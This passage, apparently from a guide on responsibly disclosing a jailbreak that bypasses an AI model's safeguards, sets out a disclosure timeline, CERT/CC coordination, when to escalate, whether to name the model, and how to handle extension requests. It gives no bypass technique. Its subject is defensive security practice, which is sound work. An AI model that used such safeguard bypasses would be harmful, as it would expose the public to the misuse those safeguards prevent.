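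| 60 | Publishes the model, the domain, the dates and the lack of a reply | Transluce's limit |
| Monthly after that | Checks with a harmless test and reports whether the bypass still works | Inference |

If the researcher hands the case to CERT/CC on day 15, CERT/CC's 45-day limit also ends on day 60. The researcher should agree on how much detail will be published before handing over the case, because CERT/CC's 2025 note on two shared bypasses described the general technique behind each.

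The researcher can move faster if the danger grows. Evidence that attackers are using the bypass would justify contacting the authorities and hosting companies that day. Anthropic's seven-day rule for software flaws under attack is a useful guide for when to warn the public, but the warning should still leave out the method. If the bypass helped with mass-casualty weapons instead of cyberattacks, the researcher should send the government summary on day 0.

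People who accept every step up to day 60 may still disagree about naming the model. Attackers would learn from an announcement that the model has a serious weakness and that nobody seems to be working on it. How much this helps them depends on what they already know. It would add very little for a model like Grok 4.5, which FAR.AI had publicly shown to be easy to break. But if the model has a reputation for strong safeguards, an announcement could attract skilled people who would otherwise have left it alone, and the researcher might reasonably wait to name it until the hosting companies have added filters.

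Others would not wait 60 days. OpenAI's own policy lets it tell third parties or the public as soon as it concludes that a vendor will not respond. Telling third parties early is easy to defend, because hosting companies can reduce the danger without the developer's help. Publishing early is harder to defend when the silence might only mean that the report went to the wrong inbox.

The developer may not reply until day 58, and then ask for another 60 days. Granting all 60 would reward it for ignoring the report, but refusing any extension could harm the public by disclosing the bypass just as work on a fix begins. The researcher could offer 14 more days if the developer names someone responsible, confirms that it can reproduce the bypass and puts some temporary protection in place. The announcement should still give the date of the first report.
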